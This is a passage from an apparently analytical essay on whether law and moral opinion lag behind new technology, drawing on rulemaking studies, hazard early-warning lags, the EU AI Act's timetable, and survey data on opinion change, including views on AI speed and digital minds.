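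The Warnock Committee was trusted to find a compromise. It included people who disagreed, heard from hundreds of others and published its dissents. But a respected committee is not enough, since the American board of 1979 proposed the same 14-day limit on embryo research and had almost no effect on the law.

Having a compromise available also helped. The 14-day limit on embryo research lies between a ban and no limit, and whole-brain death lies between stricter and looser definitions of death. Encryption has no obvious middle position, but an age limit for social media leaves room for compromise, which may be one reason Australia could adopt a limit so quickly.

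| Condition | The internet | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few practitioners | No, anyone could publish or start a service | Partly, since few companies can train the most capable models but many people can modify open ones |
| Licensing point | Mostly no | Mostly no, though training requires scarce chips and large data centres |
| Work stops without an answer | No | No |
| Body trusted to compromise | Not in the United States | Not yet |

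AI is therefore somewhat easier to regulate than the internet was. Governments could license the largest training runs much more easily than they could have licensed every website, and China already makes companies register chatbots before offering them to the public. Several countries have institutes that test advanced models for danger, but these do not broker compromises between people with opposed moral views. Cave, a law professor at Durham University, regards the Warnock report as a model for other ethically charged technologies. A committee on digital minds could follow its method by recommending how people should treat AI systems without first deciding whether those systems are conscious.

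Such a committee would lack the pressure that made the earlier compromises acceptable. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused. The biologists of 1974 were mostly academics with no products to sell, while AI companies were competing for customers and investment. Transplant surgeons also needed society to decide when a donor was dead, but a company can build and sell an AI system without anybody deciding whether the system has interests.

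## Statistical studies: how quickly regulators, legislators and researchers respond

The histories of copyright, privacy and embryo research each cover a few disputes that attracted attention. Studies that count hundreds or thousands of rules can test whether institutions in general have become slower, as Marchant's pacing problem requires, or have always been slow.

### American rulemaking since 1950

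Congress often sets the aims of a law and leaves federal agencies to write the binding details. An agency usually must publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and respond to the important ones before it issues the final rule. Since about 1990, many legal scholars have argued that this process has *ossified*. They say that courts began to demand much fuller justifications in the 1970s and presidents added reviews of costs and benefits, until agencies needed many years to finish a rule or gave up.

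Most scholars of administrative law accepted the ossification thesis, which holds that rulemaking has slowed down, before anyone had tested it on a large number of rules. Jason Webb Yackee, a law professor, and Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, then examined rules from across the federal government from 1983 to 2006. Their results largely contradicted the thesis. But the slowdown had supposedly happened several years before 1983, so their data included no rules from before it for comparison.

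For *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee searched the US government's official journal for every rule the Department of the Interior put out for comment between 1950 and 1990. The department's agencies manage public land and national parks, protect endangered species and deal with Native American tribes. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules; some proposals led to more than one rule.

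| | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |
| Rules finished within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Rules finished within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Time to finish 90% of rules | about 1 year | about 2 years |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. The Yackees based their standard for what counts as too long on the work of Thomas McGarity, the best-known proponent of the ossification thesis. He had written that some rules took one to two years in the 1960s, and he thought an average rule might later take five. Only 17 rules in the whole study took five years or more, and most of the Interior Department's rules took less than a year, so the Yackees concluded that the evidence for ossification was mixed and fairly weak.

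That conclusion is about whether rulemaking is too slow, but the pacing problem depends on whether it has become slower. The same study supports Marchant on that question, since the share of rules that the department finished within 200 days fell by half. The Yackees accept that ossification happened if the term just means that rules take longer than they used to.

Some of the slowdown came from harder subjects. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required the Fish and Wildlife Service to decide which species to protect, often on complicated scientific evidence and against political opposition. The Service finished slightly less than 60% of those rules within a year, compared with nearly all of its other rules. Agencies also began to explain their decisions. In 1959 the National Park Service could answer public comments by stating only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented".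 In 1986 it spent nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in a park near the White House. The average length of its final rules rose from 849 words to 4,014. The extra months probably brought some benefit to people who wanted to object to a rule.

A comparison of two periods can't show whether the slowdown continued. The Yackees did not find strong evidence of ossification between 1983 and 2006, which suggests that the slowdown mostly happened once, in the 1970s. If so, rulemaking has a longer lag than it had in 1960, but the lag does not keep growing.

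More recent evidence comes from the states, which have written much of America's privacy law. Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders in all fifty states for *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*. The answers suggested that state agencies issue many rules and do so quickly, and the Yackees found reason to doubt that procedural requirements limit them much. But agency leaders may overstate their own speed, and a single survey cannot show a trend.

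### Pierce's objections

Richard Pierce, a law professor who had long argued that rulemaking was ossified, replied to the 1950–1990 study in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), published alongside it. He first objects that the Yackees began timing rules too late. An agency may work on a proposal for years before publishing it, partly because courts reject final rules that the proposal did not foreshadow. A study of ninety air pollution rules by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found an average of four years' work before the proposal and a year and a half after it. At the same ratio, a rule that took two years after its proposal would have taken more than seven years in total.

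Pierce also argues that the Yackees studied the wrong rules. Agencies make thousands of rules a year, most of them uncontroversial, and he agrees that those go through quickly. He thinks ossification affects only high-stakes rules, roughly the hundred a year that the White House classes as economically significant. This is a good objection, but it weakens his first one. If major rules are so different from routine ones, the ratio from ninety major EPA rules is little help in estimating how long the Interior Department spent preparing a rule on park signs.

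Pierce's third complaint is that 1975 is a poor dividing line, because courts had begun to burden agencies in the 1960s and Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 removed some of those burdens. He would prefer to compare rulemaking before and after 1906, when Congress first both imposed procedures on an agency and told courts to review its decisions. He points to a board that Congress set up in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers exploding. It had few procedures to follow and no court could overrule it, and within five years it had done enough to cut explosions by 80%. The modern car safety agency took almost twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard.

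The steamboat board is a striking example, but Pierce chose it because it was fast. He also calls the difference the Yackees found between their two periods "relatively small", which understates some of the best evidence for his own position.

Pierce proposes defining "too long" differently, as missing the deadlines that Congress sets. A 1985 study found that the EPA had met only 17% of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. The agency was slower than Congress wanted, but Congress may have set deadlines that no agency could have met, which legislators can do without harm to themselves.

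The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Routine rulemaking works, though more slowly than before the mid-1970s. Pierce concedes that nobody has systematically studied the few rules with the highest stakes, and that earlier research mostly looked at one or a few rules at a time. A rule that settled a major dispute about a new technology would usually be one of these high-stakes rules, so nobody has measured the trend that matters most for the pacing problem.

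None of these studies measures how long it takes to settle a moral question. The Yackees measure from the date an agency proposes a rule, by which time somebody in government has already decided that there is a problem and roughly what to do about it. An agency that never proposes a rule on workplace surveillance adds nothing to the average delay, however long employees have been complaining. The Yackees acknowledge that they could not detect rules that agencies chose not to propose because they expected a fight.

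### From first warning to action

The lags are much longer when counted from the first warning that a technology does harm. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on fourteen hazards identified the earliest warnings and traced what people did about them. The cases in a second volume (2013) included leaded petrol and mercury poisoning around Minamata Bay in Japan.

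| Hazard | Early warning | Action | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898, factory inspector's report | 1998, decision to ban white asbestos | 100 |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1925, experts' testimony | 1970s, phase-out begins | about 50 |
| Mercury, Minamata | 1956, disease identified | 1968, factory stops the process | 12 |
| Ozone-destroying CFCs | 1974, scientific warning | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 |

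The later lags are shorter, but this is weak evidence that governments got faster, because a hazard that scientists discovered in 1974 could not have a hundred-year lag in a book published in 2001. The agency also looked for cases in which action came late, so its list, like Ogburn's, cannot show how often governments respond in time.

The start and end of each interval are also debatable. The asbestos lag would fall from 100 years to 33 if it ended in 1931, when Britain first regulated dust in asbestos factories. By 1934 a former chief medical inspector of factories, quoted in Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, already thought that opportunities for prevention had been "badly missed". But the inspector of 1898 knew only that the dust injured people's lungs. Researchers did not identify lung cancer as an effect of asbestos until 1955, or the cancer mesothelioma until 1960. Each discovery strengthened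 the case for a ban, so part of the 100 years was spent learning how harmful asbestos was.

The European Environment Agency wrote in 2013 that since its first volume the world had become "faster in terms of technology adoption but slower in terms of policy action". This describes the pacing problem, but the agency gives no data series on policy lags to support the claim that policy has slowed. It does explain how faster technological change would lengthen delays. By the time researchers have confirmed that a product is harmful, its makers have often changed it, and people assume that the new version is safe. Heavy investment adds to the delay, because owners of an expensive chemical plant want to recover their money before they do much to reduce its risks.

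Acting sooner would mean acting on weaker evidence, which critics of precaution expect to produce many false alarms. Researchers for the 2013 volume examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and found only four they considered genuine. In one of them, the American response to swine flu in 1976, the precautions caused some deaths. However, many of the other alarms were still in dispute, and some had never led to regulation.

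These lags measure how long it took to establish facts and overcome the companies that disputed them. Once people accepted that asbestos dust kills, hardly anyone argued that workers should be exposed to it. In disputes over embryo research or encryption, the two sides can agree on every fact and still want opposite laws, so a society might get much better at heeding scientific warnings without settling those disputes any faster.

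Rough dates for other technologies give lags of six to about twenty-five years. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States passed its first federal law on air safety in 1926, six years after Britain regulated flying. People were breaking into telephone networks by the mid-1960s, but Congress passed no general law against computer hacking until the 1980s, and a nationwide police crackdown came only in 1990. Several self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005, and Nevada passed the first state law on them in 2011. But that law mainly required officials to write rules for testing and licensing, and barely addressed who pays after a crash. A first law is much easier to date than a settlement, and the two can be decades apart. For the phonograph, the first copyright law came in 1909 and the last in 1971.

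### After a crisis

Regulators can act very quickly after a serious public failure. Shortly before 3 p.m. on 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point of this *flash crash*, the Dow Jones index was more than 9% below its previous close. Much of the trading by then was *high-frequency trading*, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. The stock exchanges already had rules for halting all trading in a panic, but only after a fall of 10%.

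On 10 June, five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a rule requiring exchanges to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. The rule began as a six-month trial and at first covered only the 500 companies in a leading index.

The commission could act so fast because it had the legal authority, the exchanges were willing, nobody wanted another flash crash, and the remedy extended one that the exchanges already used. The rules of June 2010 did not address the moral complaint about high-frequency trading. Firms paid $2,000 a month or more for six square feet of floor beside a Chicago exchange's computers so that their orders would arrive before other people's, and critics thought it unfair to profit from slower investors in this way. In 2012 a committee of the European Parliament voted to make every order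 stand for at least half a second, which would have removed much of the advantage, but the EU's final law left the requirement out. Meanwhile, profits from high-speed trading in American shares fell by about three-quarters between 2009 and 2012, according to one brokerage's estimate.

Other agencies show the same pattern. In the 1960s the US Bureau of Mines proposed three or four rules in a typical year. After an explosion killed 78 miners in 1968, Congress passed a new safety law, and the bureau proposed 44 rules from 1970 to 1972. In the 2008 financial crisis, according to Pierce, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve acted in time only because they found old statutes that let them skip the usual procedures and avoid court review.

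The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?* describes a study of two hundred years of corporate scandals and regulation. The study found that new rules tend to follow scandals and also predict later ones. The researchers attribute the later scandals to firms moving their misconduct to areas the rules do not cover, or to regulators defining wrongdoing too narrowly. The relationship varied between countries and over time, but it gives some support to the worry that rules written in an emergency fit that emergency too closely.

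A system that responds mainly to disasters will act quickly when a technology causes sudden, visible harm to obvious victims. It will act much more slowly when the harm is gradual, as with surveillance, or when people disagree about whether the victims can be harmed, as with digital minds.

### How quickly people adopt new technology

The evidence that adoption has sped up is stronger than the evidence that institutions have slowed down. In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 166 countries had adopted each of fifteen technologies, from steamships to the internet. The lag between invention and adoption averaged 45 years but was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

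In the United States, the telephone took about 44 years from its invention in 1876 to reach a third of homes. Mobile phones took about 17 years from the first commercial network to reach a third of the population, and smartphones took four years from the first iPhone. Generative AI spread even faster. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in a national survey in August 2024 that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. They put internet adoption at about 20% two years after it became a mass-market product. By October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, and more than a billion people now use AI.

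ChatGPT spread this quickly partly because most people already had a device connected to the internet, so they could try it without new equipment or infrastructure. Having tried a chatbot is also a weak measure of adoption, and in 2024 generative AI assisted only a few per cent of American working hours. A billion people can use chatbots even if organisations change slowly, as Narayanan argues.

Settlement time is counted from mass use, so faster adoption lengthens it even if the legislature moves at the same speed. Suppose that a law always arrives twenty years after an invention. If the public takes fifteen years to adopt the invention, the settlement time is five years. If the public takes two years, it is eighteen. For police searches, the time from wide use to a Supreme Court ruling fell from 47 years for the telephone to 15 for the smartphone. Counting from the first telephone and the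 first iPhone, it fell from 91 years to 19. Because the smartphone was adopted faster, counting from wide use understates how much the courts sped up.

The years after mass use matter most to people who live with a technology. Slow adoption used to give legislators time to act before a technology was widely used, as Congress did with Section 230 and Parliament did with embryo research. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, cites Collingridge's dilemma and argues that the rapid spread of generative AI makes it more likely to become entrenched before anyone has examined it properly. Klenk adds that even ethicists' well-supported claims about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

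### Research that finishes too late

Scientists who study the effects of digital products also struggle to keep up. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias, who runs a research laboratory at Cornell, argued in the journal Science in 2025 that research on online harms is too slow to be useful to governments. Companies change their products weekly or even daily and adapt them to each user, so a study can be out of date before researchers finish it.

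The University of Cambridge's account of the article describes a cycle that delays evidence. Companies spend too little on safety research, leaving it to independent scientists with far less money and limited access to data. These scientists cannot produce good evidence of cause and effect in time. Governments then have a weak case for regulation, and unregulated companies have little reason to pay for research. Matias compares this to how oil and chemical companies used the slow pace of science to avoid responsibility.

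Some of the delay is unavoidable. Researchers who want to know whether using an app at 12 affects a person's mental health at 17 have to wait five years, however quickly they analyse the results. But a finding can remain useful after a product changes. Endless scrolling and late-night notifications have survived many redesigns, and a good study of either would still have been relevant when the states took Meta to trial in 2026. Orben and Matias's argument is strongest for features that companies keep changing, such as the systems that choose what each person sees.

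In an earlier article, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Orben described a much older pattern. In 1941 an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Similar fears later arose about television, video games and social media. Each time, parents became alarmed, politicians asked scientists for answers, and the scientists started almost from scratch because they had no general theory to carry over from the previous technology. The public began to worry about a newer technology before the scientists reached firm conclusions.

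The two articles support different claims about lag. One describes a cycle that has repeated since the age of radio, which suggests that research has always been late, the constant lag that Wallach described. In the 2025 article, Orben and Matias argue that the gap has widened because products now change so fast. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of how long studies take or how soon the results become outdated, so nobody can say how much the gap has widened.

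The panics also provide an example of dissolution. Scientists never settled how much harm radio dramas did to children, and people stopped asking once children were watching television. But people still disagree about what parents and governments should do about entertainment that children find hard to resist. In response, Australia imposed a minimum age for social media in 2025, while scientists were still arguing.

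Orben and Matias want researchers to test remedies while they are still gathering evidence of harm. Panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence was enough to begin testing, and would require less if a company had obstructed independent research. Orben and Matias also propose public registries where people could report harm, like the existing ones for car crashes and polluted rivers. Such reports arrive quickly but cannot establish causes, because a distressed teenager who uses an app might have been just as distressed without it.

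All of this could shorten the factual part of a dispute. A legislature would still have to weigh a teenager's freedom against a parent's worry, although a trial showing that a two-hour limit did no good might end some arguments sooner.

### The EU's AI Act

Legislatures are harder to time than agencies. The US Congress enacted 713 public laws in 1987 and 1988 and 274 in 2023 and 2024. The drop fits Marchant's description of deadlock, although a count of laws exaggerates the decline because members now pack many measures into a few very large bills. The EU's AI Act can be studied more closely because it sets separate dates for different kinds of rule.

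The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by what people used them for, which suited a program that screened job applications but not a chatbot that could do that and many other tasks. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act came into force in August 2024, but most of its requirements took effect later.

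| Rules | Proposed | Original start | Actual or current start | Years from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First banned practices, such as social scoring | April 2021 | February 2025 | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | April 2021 | August 2026 | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | April 2021 | August 2027 | August 2028 | 7.3 |

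The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. This was very fast compared with the response to the phonograph or the telephone, but AI developers had replaced several generations of models in that time.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready, and because businesses and some governments wanted lighter rules. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 as part of a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The postponement came into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. The Act itself had taken more than three years to pass.

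The same amendments added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of Musk's platform X had prompted its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real women and of children. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal.

As with asbestos, the speed depends on where the count begins. The ban took seven and a half years if counted from June 2019, when an app called DeepNude was offering to turn photographs of women into fake nudes. But European legislators moved quickly once they took up the matter, and they could add the ban to amendments they were already negotiating.

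They also had very little moral disagreement to resolve. Most people already thought it wrong to make sexual images of someone without consent, so the law only had to apply that view to a new tool. In 2024 the EU had already told its members to make sharing non-consensual sexual deepfakes a crime. People agree much less about the matters the high-risk rules cover, such as whether an employer may let software reject job applicants without human review. Even when those rules take effect, they will mostly require documentation, testing and human oversight. An employer could comply with all of them and people could still disagree about whether the practice was fair.

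## Surveys: how quickly moral opinion changes

Settling a moral question, unlike settling a legal one, requires public opinion to change. People can revise their views, or younger people with different views can gradually replace older people. A dramatic event can make people revise a view within weeks. Replacement depends on how fast people grow up and die, which new technology has barely changed.

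### The generational limit

Suppose that 2% of adults die each year and people who have just turned 18 take their place. Suppose also that 70% of the newcomers accept some practice, compared with 40% of the people they replace, a difference of 30 points. If nobody changes their mind, acceptance rises each year by

0.02 × 30 = 0.6 percentage points

At that rate, a 20-point shift takes about 33 years.

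A replacement rate of 2% a year is slightly high. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, in an adult population of more than 260 million, which gives a rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, the same shift takes 44 years. The difference between generations could also be larger than 30 points, especially if a technology transforms childhood. With a 60-point difference and 2% replacement, the shift would take 17 years. But the difference can't exceed 100 points, so at 2%, generational replacement can't move opinion more than two points a year.

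Generational replacement also starts late. A child who was five when OpenAI released ChatGPT will turn 18 in 2035. By 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation, people who started school after ChatGPT's release will make up only about a tenth of adults. If their views differ by 30 points from those of the people they replace, they will have moved overall opinion by about three points.

### How often adults change their minds

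The generational limit would matter little if adults regularly revised their moral views. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines whether they do, using 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The measures cover subjects such as abortion, race, free speech and religion. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey's interviewers questioned three groups of people, each three times over four years.

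Someone who gives a new answer after two years may have changed their mind, but they may also have misread the question or been in a different mood. The third interview helps to separate these possibilities. In what Kiley and Vaisey call the *settled dispositions* model, people depart from a fixed tendency and then return to it. In the *active updating* model, they move to a new position and stay there until something else moves them. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two by predicting the third answer, y₃, from the first two:

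predicted y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here φ is the weight on the more recent answer. If it is 0.5, what people said two years ago is no more useful for predicting their current answer than what they said four years ago, which is what we would expect if nobody had changed their mind for good. The closer φ is to 1, the more the changes lasted. The other two numbers are α, a constant, and β, which measures how predictable the answers are overall.

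One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257 would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147, which is 18 more than expected, so less than 1% of the sample showed signs of a lasting change.

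Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for about 40% of the measures. For most measures, the share of people who changed lastingly was below 1%, and it was never above 5%. Where age made a clear difference, people aged 30 or younger had usually changed more than older people.

Gay rights were the most striking exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, at a time when Barack Obama and other political leaders were changing their public positions. Public support for legalising marijuana also rose considerably in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey found much weaker signs that individuals had changed their minds. They attribute the rise mainly to generational replacement.

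Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people revised their views on gay rights because the issue was so prominent. Only a few issues can be that prominent at once, so only a few views can change that quickly in any period. If this is right, the model of limited attention applies to public opinion as well as to legislatures. A society might change its mind quickly about one new technology but be unable to do so for ten at once. Kiley and Vaisey did not test this directly.

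### Later tests and criticism

The same researchers, Vaisey and Kiley, repeated the analysis with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They treated the three groups separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of cases and the active updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive.

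The original method could miss a nationwide change of opinion. If everybody moved in the same direction by the same amount, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would not reflect it. The 2021 paper partly answers this objection. A model in which neither individuals nor the national average changed fitted 83% of the cases acceptably, so there were few nationwide changes to miss.

Four years is also a short time to look for moral change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six panel surveys, some of which followed people for decades, and found lasting change in adults. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) points out that the two sides' results are closer than their conclusions. Lersch found gradual change on 297 of 428 questions, but the average change was only about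 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that would be about 3.5 percentage points, even if everyone moved the same way. Replacement at 0.6 points a year would move opinion by six points over the same ten years.

Edelmann and colleagues measured how much of the lasting difference between people's answers came from changes during the surveys rather than being there from the start. Across 609 questions from five countries, these changes accounted for less than 10% of the difference on average, and for close to none of it on abortion and civil liberties. Their method assumes that people change steadily in one direction, so if someone changes their mind and later changes back, it counts both changes as noise.

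Most of these questions were about subjects people had argued over for decades. Someone who has never thought about a new technology has no settled view to overcome, so opinion about it could form much faster. Edelmann and colleagues mention Covid vaccines as a possible example. The panel studies are therefore good evidence that adults rarely abandon an established view, but weaker evidence about how long they take to form one.

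### Same-sex marriage

Same-sex marriage shows how fast an established moral view can change, although technology did not raise the question. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared hundreds of attitudes that American surveys had measured repeatedly for at least ten years, and found that none had changed more or faster than attitudes toward same-sex marriage. The share of General Social Survey respondents who agreed that "Homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another" rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. By contrast, support for letting a poor woman have an abortion if she could not afford more children fell from 48.9% in 1972 to 43.9% in 2016.

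Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) cites two more series, one from the Pew Research Center and one from NBC News and the Wall Street Journal. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of people are replaced each year and that nobody changes their mind. It shows how much higher support would have had to be among newcomers than among the people they replaced to produce each rise.

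| Poll | Rise in support | Years | Points a year | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 47.6 points | 28 | 1.7 | 85 points |
| Gallup | 44 points | 26 | 1.7 | 85 points |
| Pew | 19 points | 14 | 1.4 | 68 points |
| NBC News/Wall Street Journal | 29 points | 11 | 2.6 | 132 points |

The last figure is impossible and the first two are hardly credible, which means many people must have changed their minds. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020) reaches the same conclusion from surveys of 13,483 adults, attributing most of the rise in support to a change over time that affected all ages.

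Rosenfeld offers two main explanations. Opinion began to change in 1992, when Bill Clinton became the first major presidential candidate to campaign for gay rights, although as president he signed laws that set them back. Many more gay men and lesbians also came out to their friends and families during the 1990s.

Contact with gay people might seem to change opinions even if it doesn't, because gay people are more likely to come out to friends who already support them. Lee and Mutz partly addressed this problem by following the same 1,378 people from 2008 to 2016 and comparing each person's answers over time. People became more supportive after learning that a friend or relative was gay, becoming less religious or gaining more education. Support grew by similar amounts among young and old, and among people with and without degrees. This is stronger evidence than a single survey could provide,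 though other changes in people's lives could still have affected the results.

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed exceptionally fast, but Gallup did not record majority support until 2011, fifteen years after it first asked. By 2008, campaigners had lost nearly three dozen state referendums, and many scholars still thought nationwide legalisation was out of reach.

### IVF

Americans accepted IVF sooner. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority thought that producing babies this way would be against God's will. In August 1978, a month after Louise Brown's birth, Gallup found about 60% in favour and just over a quarter opposed. The questions differed, so the polls can't give an exact rate of change, but generational replacement at 0.6 points a year would have moved opinion by only about five points in those nine years.

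Nobody followed the same people through this period, so the reasons opinion on IVF changed are less certain than for same-sex marriage. Critics had warned that IVF might produce children with severe abnormalities, but Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was healthy. Most people who wanted IVF were married couples trying to have a baby, and hardly anyone objected to that goal. IVF had also never produced a child in 1969, so many people may have had only a first reaction to revise.

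In 2024, 82% of Americans told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable. But only 49% thought it acceptable to destroy the frozen embryos left over from it, and 43% thought it wrong. Most Americans had come to accept IVF as a way to have children but were still divided over the embryos, a question British legislators took until 1990 to settle.

### When a majority falls back

A majority does not settle a moral question if it does not last. According to Gallup, support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 2022 and 2023 to 65% in May 2026. FOX 13 News' *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reports that the latest poll sampled 1,001 adults, so a six-point fall is only a little larger than chance could produce. But PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) also finds a decline, with support for laws protecting LGBTQ people from discrimination falling from 80%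 in 2022 to 68%.

Same-sex marriage would have failed a rule that required two-thirds support for ten years. Support in Gallup's polls was at that level from 2020 to 2025, then dropped below it. Anti-discrimination laws would have passed because support has stayed above two-thirds since 2015, even though it has fallen by twelve points in four years. Any such rule should therefore account for the trend in support as well as its level.

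Most of the decline is among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats' support stayed at 87%. Generational replacement could explain at most eight points of that 18-point fall. Some supporters may have stopped calling themselves Republicans, and others probably changed their minds. If people can change a moral view quickly, they can also change it back quickly, so views that change fast may take longer to become stable.

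### Whether AI is moving too fast

In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

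In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults a related question. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup asked people to choose between speed and safety, not whether AI was already developing too fast, so comparing the two polls would not show whether concern has grown.

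These answers show that many people feel outpaced, but they could feel that way even if the lag were not growing. In a 1957 national survey, about four in ten Americans agreed that science makes our way of life change too fast. In surveys for the National Science Foundation in 2016, about half agreed. Someone worried about losing their job might say that AI is moving too fast even if they thought the law was keeping up. To know whether society is falling behind, researchers need dates, such as those for copyright, for when questions arise and when people settle them.

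People can also fail to notice a backlog of unsettled moral questions. For example, a question about digital minds could stay open for decades without bothering people who had never thought about it.

The feeling still matters in practice because it gives politicians a reason to act. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

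### Opinion on digital minds

The public is much more divided about whether AI systems could matter morally. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 838 American adults and 582 AI researchers. The typical member of the public thought there was a 5% chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, and the typical AI researcher thought there was a 1% chance. For 2100, the public's estimate was 60% and the researchers' was 70%.

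The survey described moral consideration to mean that "a being matters for its own sake" and that we have a responsibility to take account of it. It specified that this could be less consideration than a human deserves. Of the 767 members of the public who rated how much different capacities contribute to deserving such consideration, 44% gave the highest rating to emotions and 25% to intelligence. More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

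Public opinion about the moral status of AI may already be changing. The Sentience Institute, a research group, surveyed a total of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues reported in 2025 that moral concern for AI had increased significantly between those years. By 2023, one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69% supported banning sentient AI. Someone can consistently believe that a sentient machine would deserve rights and that nobody should build one.

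Most people in these surveys were judging something they thought did not yet exist, and their answers may not predict how they would behave. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which people could earn more money by harming an AI. On average, they harmed it in only 1.8 of 3 rounds, although they did not think it was sentient. Many said harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. People may therefore want to protect an AI without believing it has experiences. They may also do little to protect an AI they believe does have experiences, as many people do little to protect farm animals.

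Experts disagree about where public opinion on digital minds will end up. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, 50 of the 67 participants estimated what share of citizens would come to believe that digital minds should have basic protection from harm. Their median answer was 50%, but the middle half of the answers spanned more than 33 percentage points. Even if the median is right, citizens would be evenly split and the moral question would be far from settled.

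Some of the experts expected contact with AI systems to increase moral concern for them, as contact with gay people did. People who came out were usually telling friends and relatives something true about themselves, whereas what an AI says about its feelings depends partly on how its developer trained it. Contact with AI could therefore change opinion quickly without making it better informed.

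## Experiments: whether deliberation can be made faster

The idea that open moral questions will pile up depends on technology speeding up while people continue to deliberate slowly. Experiments can test part of this by giving people better information, a structured discussion or help from AI, and measuring how far their views move.

To settle a moral question, people usually gather facts, look for a compromise that most of them can accept, convince everyone else that it is legitimate, and then enact and enforce it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an American dispute over how to allocate kidneys for transplant. Critics thought the old rules might be unfair to elderly patients and paid too little attention to medical urgency. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, a new formula that weighed ten factors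 won wide praise from doctors and patients.

### Deliberative polling

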